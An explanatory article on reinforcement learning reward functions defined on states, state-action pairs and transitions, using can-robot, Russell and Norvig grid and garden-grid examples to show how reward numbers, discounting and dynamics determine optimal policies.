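# Reward functions on states and on state-action pairs: how they say what a reinforcement learning agent should do

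## States, actions and reward functions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise the total of a number called reward. Its designers write a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation, or to each situation together with what the system does in it. A learning algorithm then searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward. According to OpenAI's introductory course *Key Concepts in RL*, researchers have trained programs this way to play Go, control robots and follow human instructions. Designers tell the system what they want largely through the reward function, so it matters what the function can express and how its numbers determine what the system should do.

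### The vocabulary

Reinforcement learning problems are usually modeled as Markov decision processes. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) give the example of a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. This section uses the same robot to introduce the terms.

The *agent* makes the choices. Here it is the software that decides what the robot does next. The *environment* is everything else, even the robot's battery, motors and gripper, because Sutton and Barto place outside the agent whatever it cannot change at will. They also place the calculation of reward outside the agent. Reward defines the agent's task, and an agent that could change its reward at will would have no fixed task to learn.

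A *state* is everything the model records about the situation at one moment. The can robot's model records only whether the battery is high or low, so it has two states. An *action* is something the agent can choose to do in a state. On a low battery, the robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go and recharge. The *dynamics* are the probabilities that each action in each state leads to each next state. For example, searching on a high battery might leave it high with probability 0.7 and run it down to low with probability 0.3.

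These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means here. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state rather than a claim about the world. If something in the past affects what happens next, the modeller has to include a record of it in the state.

A *policy* is a rule for choosing the agent's action in each state, such as "search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low". Some policies are random and give each action a probability.

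The *reward* is a single number the agent receives after each action. The can-collecting robot receives 1 for every can and −3 whenever its battery dies and somebody has to rescue it. In everyday use, the word suggests pleasure, but Taha warns against that reading even for people in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, because an athlete may endure painful training for a reward that lies elsewhere.

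Rewards arrive one at a time, so comparing whole courses of events takes a further quantity, the *return*. It is the sum of all the rewards along the way, with later ones shrunk by a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The first reward counts in full, the second is multiplied by γ, the third by γ², and so on. With γ = 0.9, a robot that finds a can on its first step, nothing on its second and another can on its third has a return of 1 + 0 + 0.81 = 1.81.

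*Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021) gives two reasons to discount future rewards. People prefer to get the same reward sooner, and later rewards may never come. For example, γ = 0.9 can stand for a 10% chance, at every step, of never reaching the next one. There is also a technical reason: in a task that never ends, an undiscounted sum can be infinite, and two infinite sums give no basis for preferring one policy to the other. With discounting, a reward of 1 per step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. Many tasks do end, such as games or trips through a maze. One complete run of such a task is called an *episode*, and γ can safely be 1 as long as every episode ends.

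The dynamics are random, and sometimes the policy is too, so the agent tries to maximise the expected return, which is the average return over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A policy with the highest possible expected return is an *optimal policy*.

### Three forms of reward function

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that an agent can earn reward for reaching a particular state or for taking an action in its current state. The first kind of reward function is written R(s) and the second R(s,a), where s is the state and a is the action. The most general of the usual forms, R(s,a,s′), also depends on the next state, s′.

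A small grid shows how much these forms differ in size. It comes from Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, and Gao uses a version of it. The grid has three rows of four cells, and a wall fills one cell, leaving 11. The robot can try to move up, down, left or right. It moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. One cell ends the episode with a reward of 1 and another ends it with −1.

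| Form | Name | Example | Numbers for the designer to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| R(s) | state-based reward | −0.04 for any ordinary cell | 11 |
| R(s,a) | state-action reward | a charge for choosing "up" in one particular cell | 11 × 4 = 44 |
| R(s,a,s′) | transition reward | a charge for choosing "up" in that cell and slipping left | 11 × 4 × 11 = 484 |

Most of the 484 numbers are never used, because a move in this grid can end in at most three different cells. For example, a designer doesn't need to set a reward for moving from one corner directly to the opposite one. In a grid where moves never fail, each action in each cell leads to exactly one next cell, so the transition form needs no more numbers than the state-action form.

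Chance is what gives the transition form something to add. The can robot's search on a low battery earns −3 if the battery dies and a positive number if it holds out, from the same state and the same action. Even here a state-action reward can stand in, because Sutton and Barto define r(s,a) as the expected reward, averaged over what might happen next:

r(s,a) = Σ p(s′|s,a) r(s,a,s′), summed over all next states s′,

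where p(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′. Suppose the battery dies with probability 0.2 and the search otherwise brings in two cans on average. The state-action reward is then 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−3) = 1. An agent that cares only about expected return loses nothing by working with that 1. The 1 does, however, mix what the designer cares about, cans and rescues, with how good the battery happens to be.

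None of the three forms depends on earlier events, and all three are commonly called *Markov reward*. A designer who wants to give a bonus for the tenth can of the day has to include a count of cans in the state, because otherwise the tenth can would get the same reward as the first.

The shortest form, R(s), doesn't specify whether the agent receives a state's reward when it enters the state or when it acts there. OpenAI writes the reward at time t as R(sₜ), which ties it to the agent's current state, while Gao defines R(s) as the reward for entering state s. Under Gao's definition, a state-based reward is a transition reward that depends only on where the agent ends up. *MDP*, a worked version of the same grid in code, attaches the rewards to transitions, with 1 and −1 for moves into the two final cells and −0.04 for every other move. Gao gives the same numbers for entering cells, so a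 robot making the same moves collects the same rewards.

### The designer's task and the reward that expresses it

The *reward hypothesis* holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be understood as maximising the expected value of the "cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", where a scalar is a single number. Bowling and colleagues trace the hypothesis to Richard Sutton in 2004 in their paper *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022). It holds only for goals that meet certain requirements, which they set out to specify in full.

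In September 2025, Sutton told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that in reinforcement learning "the right thing to do is the thing that gets you reward", and that without a goal there is no right or wrong and no better or worse. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) more precisely attributes this standard to the reward function *together with the implicit call to maximise*. Both are needed because someone could use the same table of rewards, with −3 next to "battery dead", to find the worst policy. The table determines which policies the agent should follow only when combined with the instruction to make the expected return as large as possible, at a stated γ.

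The numbers also have an author. Reward is "part of the model, not a fact of nature", as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent text, has it, and whoever builds the model had something in mind when choosing them. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, separate these two things with a pair of characters. Alice, the designer, thinks of a task. She then writes a reward function, and perhaps picks γ, to convey the task to Bob, a learning agent who does nothing but maximise reward. What a task *is* is one question, and what signal can get it across to Bob is another. Abel and colleagues propose to treat reward as an answer only to the question about the signal. Alice may know far more about the environment than Bob can perceive, and she may think of her task in terms that have nothing to do with numbers. (*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026)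 proposes a related separation for representations of goals, with terms from linguistics and logic.)

In this sense, a reward function specifies what the agent should do. Alice uses it to express her task to Bob, who responds only to reward. It can fail to capture what she wants even if Bob maximizes it perfectly.

An exercise in Sutton and Barto shows how easily a reward function can omit something the designer wants. A designer wants a robot to get out of a maze, gives it a reward of 1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, and does not discount. After a while the robot stops improving. Every escape earns a return of 1, however many steps it takes, so a robot that always gets out eventually cannot increase its return. The designer presumably wanted the robot to escape quickly, but the reward doesn't express that. A reward of −1 for every step before the escape would. The discount factor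 can also express it, because with the original reward and γ below 1, a later escape brings a smaller return.

Alice's task can also include how behaviours that fall short of the best compare with one another. In the Russell and Norvig grid, where Abel and colleagues picture one terminal cell as a fire, the obvious task is to reach the goal as quickly as possible. That description does not distinguish an agent that walks straight into the fire from one that never leaves the start, though Alice surely minds the fire more. Abel and colleagues therefore allow tasks that rank behaviours from better to worse, and they count a reward function as expressing such a task only if the returns follow Alice's ranking. They prove that some of these tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward function.

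Sutton and Barto give the standard advice that designers should use reward to communicate what the agent should achieve, never how. In chess, for example, the designer should reward winning but not captures, because an agent rewarded for captures may find a way to take pieces and lose the game. This advice fits a little awkwardly with state-action rewards, which let a designer reward or penalize how the agent reaches a result. Captures in chess are only a means to winning, but sometimes the designer also cares how the result is reached, and then a reward for the result alone leaves out part of the task.

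### The garden grid

A gardener wants a robot to cross a garden, and the shortest way leads over the flowers. The garden has six cells:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| Gravel 1 | Gravel 2 | Gravel 3 |
| Start | Flowerbed | Goal |

The robot begins in Start. It can reach Goal in two moves by crossing the Flowerbed, or in four by going up and around on the gravel. The state is only the cell the robot is in, so a robot in Gravel 3 is in the same state whether or not it trampled flowers on the way.

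The robot can take the actions up, down, left and right in every cell except Goal. Moves are deterministic. A move off the edge leaves the robot where it is and counts as arriving in that cell again. Entering Goal gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

The robot receives state-based rewards on arrival, as in Gao's grid. It therefore receives nothing for beginning in Start, and it receives the Flowerbed's reward, whatever its value, each time it arrives there. The reward for its first move counts in full, the reward for its second is multiplied by 0.9, and the reward for each later move is multiplied by one more factor of 0.9 than the last.

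The gardener still has to choose the other rewards. She could penalize the Flowerbed state itself, using R(Flowerbed), so that the robot incurs the penalty whichever side it enters from. Or she could penalize an action in a particular state, using R(Start, right) for the step from Start onto the flowers. A robot that goes up to Gravel 2 and then down onto the same flowers would then incur no penalty, unless she penalizes that step as well.

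## How reward numbers settle which action is best

The gardener gives the garden robot a reward of 10 for entering Goal and, so far, 0 for everything else. None of the four moves from Start enters Goal, so they all earn an immediate reward of 0. To rank them, the robot has to compare the returns they lead to.

The short route over the flowers has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The gravel route takes two more moves, so its return is 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. The short route has the higher return, so the robot should cross the flowers. The difference of 1.71 comes entirely from the delay, since no reward yet depends on the flowers.

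### Values and the Bellman equation

Comparing whole routes is easy when there are only two, but it becomes impractical in larger environments, especially when moves can fail and the agent can't be sure which route it will end up on. The standard method instead gives each state a *value*, which is the expected return from that state onward under a given policy.

A state's value can differ greatly from the rewards available there. Sutton and Barto illustrate this with a five-by-five grid in which any move out of a certain cell gives a reward of 10 and takes the agent to the bottom row. Bumping into the edge gives a reward of −1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If the agent moves at random, the cell with the reward of 10 has a value of only 8.8, because the agent is likely to hit the edge after it lands. If the agent follows the best policy, the cell's value is 24.4, because the agent keeps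 returning to collect the 10.

The values under the best policy satisfy an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. The *Bellman optimality equation* is

V(s) = max over a of Σ p(s′|s,a) [r(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)], summed over all next states s′.

The value of a state is the expected reward from taking the best action there plus the expected discounted value of the next state. This gives one equation for each state, and in a finite problem with a discount factor γ below 1, exactly one set of values satisfies them all.

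The garden robot's moves never fail, so the equation needs no average and becomes V(s) = max [r + 0.9V(s′)]. Goal has a value of 0 because the episode ends there and no more reward can come. The cells next to Goal are worth 10, the cells one move further away are worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and Gravel 1 is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| Gravel 1: 8.1 | Gravel 2: 9 | Gravel 3: 10 |
| Start: 9 | Flowerbed: 10 | Goal: 0 |

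A computer can find these numbers by *value iteration*. It sets every value to 0, then repeatedly computes the right-hand side of the equation for every state and uses the results as the new values. In the garden the values are correct after three rounds. Russell and Norvig's grid, where the robot sometimes slips sideways, took 58 rounds in the code of *MDP*. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto estimate that solving its equations exactly would take thousands of years, so researchers approximate the solutions to large problems.

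The agent's choice depends on the value of each action, usually written Q(s,a). This is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the best policy afterwards:

Q(s,a) = Σ p(s′|s,a) [r(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)].

In Start, Q is 9 for right, 8.1 for left, 8.1 for down and 7.29 for up. Left and down bump the robot against the edge of the garden, but they have a higher Q than going up onto the gravel because a bump wastes one move and the detour wastes two. An action's *advantage* is its Q minus the Q of the best action in the same state, so going up has an advantage of −1.71. If the gardener wants the robot to take the gravel, she has to make the first step onto the flowers worse by at least 1.71.

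Once an agent has the Q-values, it can choose the action with the highest Q-value in its current state without further planning. This choice is optimal in the long run because each Q-value already includes future rewards. Two actions can tie, as they do at Gravel 2, where going down to the flowers and going right to Gravel 3 both have a Q-value of 9. More than one policy is therefore optimal here, even though the optimal values are unique.

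### Learning the values by trial and error

Value iteration needs the dynamics and the reward function in advance. *Q-learning*, an algorithm from 1989, estimates the same Q-values from experience. The agent keeps a table with one number for each action in each state. After every move, it adjusts the number for the action it has just taken:

new Q(s,a) = old Q(s,a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − old Q(s,a)].

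Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the state it has reached, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The bracket is the difference between the new estimate of the action's value and the old one in the table. The *learning rate* α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that difference the agent corrects in one update.

Suppose the garden robot starts with a table of zeros, uses α = 0.5, and takes the short route three times. The reward at Goal affects earlier entries in the table one cell at a time. On the first trip, the step onto the flowers earns nothing and leads to a cell that has only zeros, so its entry stays at 0. The step into Goal earns 10, and its entry rises to 5. On the second trip, the step onto the flowers leads to a cell with an entry of 5, so its entry moves halfway from 0 to 0.9 × 5 and becomes 2.25. On the third trip it reaches 4.5, and with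 more trips it approaches 9, the value that the Bellman equation gives.

The robot also has to try actions that look bad. If it finds the gravel route first and then always takes the action with the highest entry, the untried step onto the flowers keeps its entry of 0 and the robot never discovers that it is worth 9. With a table like this one, Q-learning converges to the correct values with probability 1 if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and α shrinks at a suitable rate. The rewards and the dynamics determine those values, while exploration and the learning rate affect whether and how soon the agent learns them.

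### Adding a constant to every move

Suppose the gardener adds the same bonus c to the reward for every move, including the move into Goal. Even a uniform bonus like this can change which action is best.

In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward does not change which policy is best. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* includes an exercise to prove that this adds the same amount, c/(1 − γ), to the value of every state under every policy. Every policy collects the extra c at every step forever, so it cannot favour one policy over another. The signs of the rewards therefore don't matter in such a task, only the differences between them.

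The next exercise asks about tasks that can end. There the number of bonuses depends on how long the agent takes, and the agent has some control over that. In the garden grid, a route that enters Goal on move n has a return of

10c + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ × (10 − 9c).

If c is below 10/9, the last bracket is positive and the robot does best by reaching Goal in as few moves as possible. If c is above 10/9, the bracket is negative and every extra move before Goal brings the return closer to 10c. The robot gets the full 10c only by never entering Goal, for example by moving against the edge of the garden forever.

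| Bonus per move | Short route | Gravel route | Never entering Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 7.29 | 0 |
| 1 | 10.9 | 10.73 | 10 |
| 10/9 | 11.11 | 11.11 | 11.11 |
| 2 | 12.8 | 14.17 | 20 |

A bonus of 2 even reverses the order of the two routes, and the gravel route then ranks above the flower route only because it takes longer.

Sutton and Barto's single notation for both kinds of task helps to explain the difference. It represents the end of an episode as a state that leads only back to itself and gives a reward of 0 forever. The gardener adds her bonus to every move before the end but not to those zeros, which makes continuing more attractive compared with stopping. If she added c to the zeros as well, every policy would gain 10c and the robot would take the short route again.

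A designer can multiply all the rewards by the same positive number in either kind of task without changing which action is best, since that multiplies every return equally. Potential-based shaping doesn't change the best action either, because it rewards progress in a way that adds the same total to every route from a given start.

### The price of a step in Russell and Norvig's grid

The best-known demonstration of how a per-step reward changes behaviour comes from *Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter in the third edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook. It uses the eleven-cell grid with the slipping robot, laid out like this:

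| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| | | | +1 |
| | wall | | −1 |
| Start | | | |

There is no discounting. The two exits keep their rewards of 1 and −1, and Russell and Norvig vary the reward R that the robot gets in every other cell.

| Reward per step | Best policy |
|---|---|
| below −1.6284 | take the nearest exit, even if it is −1 |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | take the shortest way to +1 and accept the risk of slipping into −1 |
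| −0.04 | from the third cell of the bottom row, go the long way round to +1 |
| −0.0221 to 0 | take no risk at all, even if that means walking into walls |
| above 0 | avoid both exits forever |

These ranges leave gaps because the chapter mentions six further policies that are best for other values of R.

With a step reward of −0.04, the choice of action in the third cell of the bottom row is close. Going up is the shortcut to +1, but it passes next to −1, while going left is the long way round. *MDP* gives a Q-value of 0.651 for left and 0.633 for up. A step reward of −0.05 would be enough to make the shortcut better.

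When the reward per move is between −0.0221 and 0, a robot beside the −1 exit keeps trying to walk into the wall on its other side. It stays put four times out of five and otherwise slips up or down, so it can't land on −1. This wastes many moves, but each one lowers the total reward so little that even a small chance of losing the +1 matters more.

Another exercise in *Making Complex Decisions* is to find all the thresholds, the values of R at which two policies are equally good. The exercise includes the hint that the value of any fixed policy changes linearly with R. Without discounting, that value is R times the expected number of moves, plus the average reward at the exit.

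The most negative threshold can be worked out this way. Suppose the robot is in the cell beside −1. If it heads up towards +1, it needs 2.33 moves on average, and its exit reward averages 0.75. If it deliberately steps into −1, it needs 1.38 moves, and its exit reward averages −0.82. Heading for +1 therefore gains 1.57 at the exit and costs 0.95 of a move. Once a move costs more than 1.57/0.95, or about 1.65, the robot should walk into −1. (Gao's map for this range has the robot heading for +1 from that cell, which is wrong for any cost above 1.65.)

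That result differs slightly from the third edition's 1.6284. Smith's slides for a University of Pennsylvania course, *Expectimax and Utilities*, do give −1.65, and they have −0.03 where the third edition has −0.0221. The form of the reward is an obvious possible cause, since the third edition uses a state-based reward, R(s), while the fourth edition and Smith attach rewards to transitions.

The change of form does not affect which policy is best. In the third edition, the robot receives the step reward for every ordinary cell it occupies, including the one it starts in. With transition rewards, it receives the exit's reward instead of the step reward on its last move, so under every policy that reaches an exit it receives the step reward exactly one time fewer. At a step reward of −0.04, the value of Start is 0.705 in the third edition and 0.745 in *MDP*, and the values of the other ordinary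 cells differ by the same 0.04. Because this shift is the same for all these policies, it does not change the step reward at which two of them have equal value.

The −1.6284 is probably a small error. The other disagreement seems to come from two different cells. Solving the Bellman equations shows that the robot beside the −1 exit begins walking into the wall at −0.0274, which Smith appears to have rounded to −0.03. The robot in the bottom right corner, directly below the −1 exit, doesn't turn away from it until −0.0221. The whole policy is free of risk only above that value.

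### The same number in different problems

How bad a reward of −0.04 or −1 is depends on what else the agent can get. When each step has a large negative reward, the robot that walks into the −1 state is maximising its return, because every alternative would give it a lower one.

The effect of the −0.04 step reward also depends on the exit rewards. If the exits gave rewards of 10 and −10, a step reward of −0.04 would have the same effect as −0.004 in the original grid, and the best policy would take no risks. If they gave 0.02 and −0.02, it would have the same effect as −2 in the original grid, and a robot beside the negative exit should step into it.

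The best action also depends on the discount factor γ. In the garden grid, the robot never enters Goal if its bonus per move is above 10(1 − γ)/γ. With γ = 0.9 this threshold is 10/9, so a robot that gets a bonus of 1 per move still goes to Goal. With γ = 0.99 it is about 0.1, so the same bonus keeps the robot out forever. The threshold falls to 0 as γ approaches 1, which is why any positive step reward makes the robot avoid the exits in Russell and Norvig's undiscounted grid.

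In another exercise in Russell and Norvig's chapter, the discount factor γ alone determines the best action. An agent chooses once between two corridors. The first gives a reward of 50 immediately and then −1 on each of the next hundred steps, while the second gives −50 and then 1 on each of the next hundred. Without discounting, the second corridor is better by 100. The agent should choose the first if γ is below about 0.984 and the second if γ is above it. Russell and Norvig compare this to deciding whether to dump pollutants into a lake.

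Changing the dynamics can change which action is best even when every reward stays the same. With a reward of −0.04 per step, the robot in the third cell of the bottom row should take the long way round, because it might slip into the −1 cell on the shortcut. If its moves never failed, it should take the shortcut. The shortcut would take three moves and the long way seven, so with rewards on transitions, their returns would be 0.92 and 0.76.

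## What changes when reward attaches to actions instead of states

The garden robot crosses the flowers unless the gardener lowers the reward for the first step onto them by at least 1.71. She could attach a penalty to the Flowerbed cell or to the choice of stepping into it. If every move succeeds, the two penalties have the same effect. Either way, a penalty of 2 lowers the short route's return from 9 to 7, so the robot takes the gravel route, which returns 7.29. But if a move can take the robot to an unintended cell, the two penalties can make different routes optimal. They also differ when two actions lead to the same cell, because a reward on cells can't make one action better than the other.

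### From states to actions by averaging

A designer can turn a transition reward into a state-action reward by averaging it over next states, as with the can robot's search on a low battery. To see why this preserves the expected return of every policy, take any policy, write V for its values, and split the value of an action into two sums:

Q(s,a) = Σ p(s′|s,a) r(s,a,s′) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′).

The rewards for particular next states appear only in the first sum, which is their average. If two reward functions have the same averages, each action therefore has the same value under both, whatever the policy.

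The same averaging works for a state-based reward paid on arrival:

r(s,a) = Σ p(s′|s,a) R(s′).

Both averages use the dynamics, p, so the conversion is correct only for those dynamics. As Batra (2026), in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, points out, one transition reward can produce different state-action rewards under different dynamics. Suppose a gust sometimes blows the garden robot into the Flowerbed when it moves right from Gravel 1. Here are three ways to reward that move, with the average reward for three gust probabilities:

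| Reward for reaching Gravel 2 | Reward for landing in the Flowerbed | No gusts | Gust probability 0.2 | Gust probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.7 | 0 | −0.34 | −0.85 |
| −0.34 | −0.34 | −0.34 | −0.34 | −0.34 |
| 1 | −5.7 | 1 | −0.34 | −2.35 |

With a gust probability of 0.2, a robot that maximises expected return has no reason to act differently under any of the three. It might have a reason if the probability were lower or higher.

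Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove how far apart such rewards can drift. Wherever the dynamics change, there is a transition reward that has the same average as before under the old dynamics and any average at all under the new ones. To find it, one solves two linear equations, one for each set of probabilities. Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, so the equations always have a solution. (This is one reason why a reward inferred from behaviour can fail in a changed environment, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that it carries over to new dynamics only if the inference pins it down up to a constant.)

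Averaging therefore leaves the designer fewer numbers to specify, but she has to recompute the averages whenever the wind changes. It also hides how widely the rewards vary, which would matter for an agent built to avoid risk.

If the reward is state-based, the gardener can avoid the probabilities by rewarding or penalizing the robot for its next action in a cell, whichever action that is, instead of for arriving there. Dividing by γ makes up for the delay, which gives r(s,a) = R(s)/γ. A penalty of 1.7 for arriving in the Flowerbed becomes a penalty of about 1.89 on every action the robot takes there. The robot then needs one extra move in Goal to receive its reward of 10/0.9, or about 11.11, before the episode ends. If Start has a reward of its own, the robot also receives that at the outset, which adds the same amount to every policy's return.

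Batra compares the three forms of reward by how much of an environment's dynamics an observer could work out from knowing which actions are best for every possible reward of one form. With transition rewards, the observer can work out almost any dynamics exactly, provided that every action has some chance of leading to every state and at least one state offers a choice of actions. The observer can work out less with state-action rewards, and least with state-based rewards.

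Transition rewards can reveal how likely a gust is because their average depends on its probability. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching Gravel 2 and −4 for landing in the Flowerbed. Lowering the gust probability from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the move's average reward from 0 to 0.5, so comparing the move with another action at Gravel 1 can distinguish the two probabilities. With a state-action reward, the designer sets the average directly, and the wind can affect the best action only through the value of the cells where the robot ends up.

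### From actions to states by adding memory

Russell and Norvig ask readers to convert a transition reward into a state-action reward, and a state-action reward into a state-based one, so that the optimal policies correspond (aimacode, *Exercise 17.6*, on the textbook's companion site).

Busa (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Exercises*, solves the first part without averaging by adding an in-between state for every combination of state, action and next state. An action takes the agent to one of these in-between states with the original probability, and a single forced move then takes it to the next state. The agent receives its reward for the forced move.

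Each original move now takes two moves, so the discount factor becomes √γ. The reward arrives one new move late, so Busa divides it by √γ. With γ = 0.9, the new discount factor is about 0.949 and a penalty of 1.7 becomes about 1.79. The new rewards contain no probabilities and stay correct when the wind changes. However, the model is larger. The six-cell garden with its gust would need 21 in-between states.

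To turn a state-action reward into a state-based one, the designer can write the last action into the state. After a move, the new state is the triple (s,a,s′), which records where the robot was, what it chose there and where it is now. Its reward on arrival is

R(s,a,s′) = r(s,a).

This is a reward on states, because the triple is now a single state, even though it looks like a transition reward. Each trajectory in the old problem corresponds to exactly one in the new problem, with the same probability and the same rewards at the same times. Every policy therefore has the same return in both problems, whatever the dynamics, and γ does not change.

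The triple also includes the previous cell because the action alone isn't always enough. In the windy garden, a robot that chooses "right" can enter the Flowerbed deliberately from Start, or accidentally from Gravel 1 if it meets a gust. If the state held only "Flowerbed, last action right", the gardener couldn't penalise the deliberate step without also penalising the accident.

Memory makes learning slower. A Q-learning table for the windy garden has 20 entries, one for each of four actions in five cells. With the triples it has 80. The best action still depends only on the current cell. But the algorithm treats each way of reaching the Flowerbed as a separate state, so it has to learn separately for each one that Goal is to the right.

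Longer memories require far more states. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) estimates that recording a whole history of H steps can require on the order of (|S| + |A|)ᴴ states, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of original states and actions. For six cells, four actions and ten steps, that is ten billion states.

Usually a designer needs only a summary of the past. In the problem that paper studies, one extra number for each objective is enough. *Rewarding Behaviors* automates the search for such a summary. The designer uses a logic for statements about time to specify which sequences of events deserve reward, and an algorithm adds the states needed to track them.

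### Two actions that lead to the same cell

Now suppose there is no wind, and the robot can enter the Flowerbed from Start in two ways. It can step carefully between the plants or it can trample them. Both actions always lead to the Flowerbed, and the state is still only the robot's cell. Under any state-based reward,

Q(Start, step carefully) = R(Flowerbed) + γV(Flowerbed) = Q(Start, trample).

A larger penalty on the Flowerbed lowers both values equally, and changing γ or the rewards elsewhere also leaves them equal. If crossing the flowers is still the best route, whether the robot tramples them depends only on how its algorithm breaks ties. With rewards on states, any two actions in a state have equal values if they lead to the same next states with the same probabilities.

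One remedy is to attach the reward to the action. With R(Start, trample) = −1.7, trampling has a value of 7.3 and stepping carefully keeps its value of 9.

The other remedy is to record the condition of the flowers in the state. A yes-or-no record leads to repeated penalties, because crushed flowers stay crushed. If every state with crushed flowers carries a penalty of 1.7, a robot that tramples them receives the penalty on arriving in the Flowerbed and again on arriving in Goal. Its return is −1.7 + 0.9 × (10 − 1.7) = 5.77. To apply the penalty only once, the gardener needs a record with three settings (intact, crushed on the last move, crushed earlier) and a penalty on the middle one. The value of trampling is then 7.3 again.

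The remedies give the same numbers here, but the record penalises crushed flowers, while the penalty on trampling applies to the choice of action. If a careful step crushed the flowers one time in ten, the record would lower the step's value by 0.17, and the penalty on trampling would leave it at 9. The record also requires a robot that can detect whether flowers are crushed, while the penalty on trampling requires only that the robot can identify the action it chose.

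### The gust and the two penalties

The robot again has its original four actions, and the wind blows with a fixed strength. When the robot moves right from Gravel 1, a gust carries it into the Flowerbed with probability 0.2, and otherwise it reaches Gravel 2. All other moves succeed.

Before the gardener adds any penalty, the gust helps the robot on the gravel route. Being blown into the Flowerbed saves a move, because the Flowerbed is one move from Goal and Gravel 2 is two moves away. Gravel 1 has a value of 0.9 × (0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 10) = 8.28, so the gravel route from Start is worth 0.9 × 8.28 = 7.452, up from 7.29 without the wind.

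The gardener now sets the penalty at 1.7. She can apply it whenever the robot chooses to step onto the flowers, or whenever the robot arrives there for any reason.

| Penalty of 1.7 for | Short route | Gravel route | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| choosing to step onto the flowers | 9 − 1.7 = 7.3 | 7.452 | gravel |
| being on the flowers, however it came about | 9 − 1.7 = 7.3 | 7.452 − 0.9 × 0.2 × 1.7 = 7.146 | flowers |

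The short route has the same return in both rows because a robot that takes it chooses to move onto the flowers and also lands on them. The gravel route's returns differ by 0.306, which is the penalty of 1.7 multiplied by the probability of a gust and discounted once, because the gust comes on the second move.

With a penalty for being on the flowers, the robot goes straight across them, because it might end up on them even if it takes the detour. The detour lowers the return by 9 − 7.452 = 1.548 through delay. Under the penalty for choosing to go onto the flowers, the detour avoids the whole 1.7, which is more than it loses. Under the penalty for being there, the detour saves only 1.7 − 0.306 = 1.394, which is less than it loses.

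As a result, the robot that pays for being on the flowers walks on them on every trip, and the robot that pays only for choosing them lands there on one trip in five. A gardener who cares only about the flowers would be better served here by the penalty on the choice. The robot that crosses isn't making a mistake, though. At a price of 1.7 per visit, avoiding the flowers isn't worth the delay. The penalty for choosing makes the robot take the gravel when it is above 1.548, and the penalty for being there does so when it is above about 1.888. Between those two numbers they disagree, and outside them the robot takes the same route under both. (The contrast resembles the one in ethics between duties, which concern what an agent does, and outcomes.)

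Averaging shows where the two penalties differ. The penalty for being on the flowers is equivalent to a state-action reward that also subtracts 0.2 × 1.7 = 0.34 for moving right from Gravel 1, which in effect penalizes the robot for taking the risk.

The gardener could cancel that penalty while still using rewards on cells by giving a reward of 0.425 for arriving in Gravel 2. Because 0.8 × 0.425 = 0.34, the gravel route would again be worth 7.452. But 0.425 is right only for the current gust probability. If that probability rose to 0.5, she would need a reward of 1.7 on Gravel 2, and the robot would do best to stay there forever, bumping against the edge of the garden to keep collecting the reward.

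### When the same reward meets different dynamics

In the garden, a large enough penalty on the Flowerbed always makes the robot take the gravel, because a robot that lands there can leave at once. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) describes a case where no penalty on the bad state is large enough.

In their example, an agent has two routes to a goal worth 1. The first passes through a bad state for one step. The second reaches the goal safely with probability 1 − p, but with probability p the agent slips into another bad state and stays there forever. The designer wants to maximize the agent's chance of reaching the goal without ever entering a bad state. The first route always enters one, so she wants the agent to take the second for any p below 1.

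Let each step in a bad state carry a penalty r. With rewards on arrival, the first route has a return of γ − r and the second has a return of (1 − p)γ − pr/(1 − γ). The second is better when

r × (1 − p/(1 − γ)) > pγ.

Littman and colleagues use γ = 0.8, so being stuck forever is penalized as much as five immediate visits. If p is 0.1, the second route averages the equivalent of half an immediate visit, and any penalty above 0.16 gives the desired result. If p is 0.3, it averages one and a half, compared with one for the first route. Raising the penalty then makes the second route look even worse, because the penalty applies to every visit even though the designer only cares whether any occur.

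They fix this by adding memory, so that the state records whether the agent has already entered a bad state. After that, the agent can no longer earn the reward for success. It therefore earns nothing on the first route, but can still earn the reward on the second whenever p is below 1.

Penalizing the action would also work. If the designer removes the penalty on bad states and instead gives a penalty of 0.8 for taking the first route, the second route is better for every p below 1. But she then has to know in advance which action leads through the bad state. With the memory, the agent can discover this itself.

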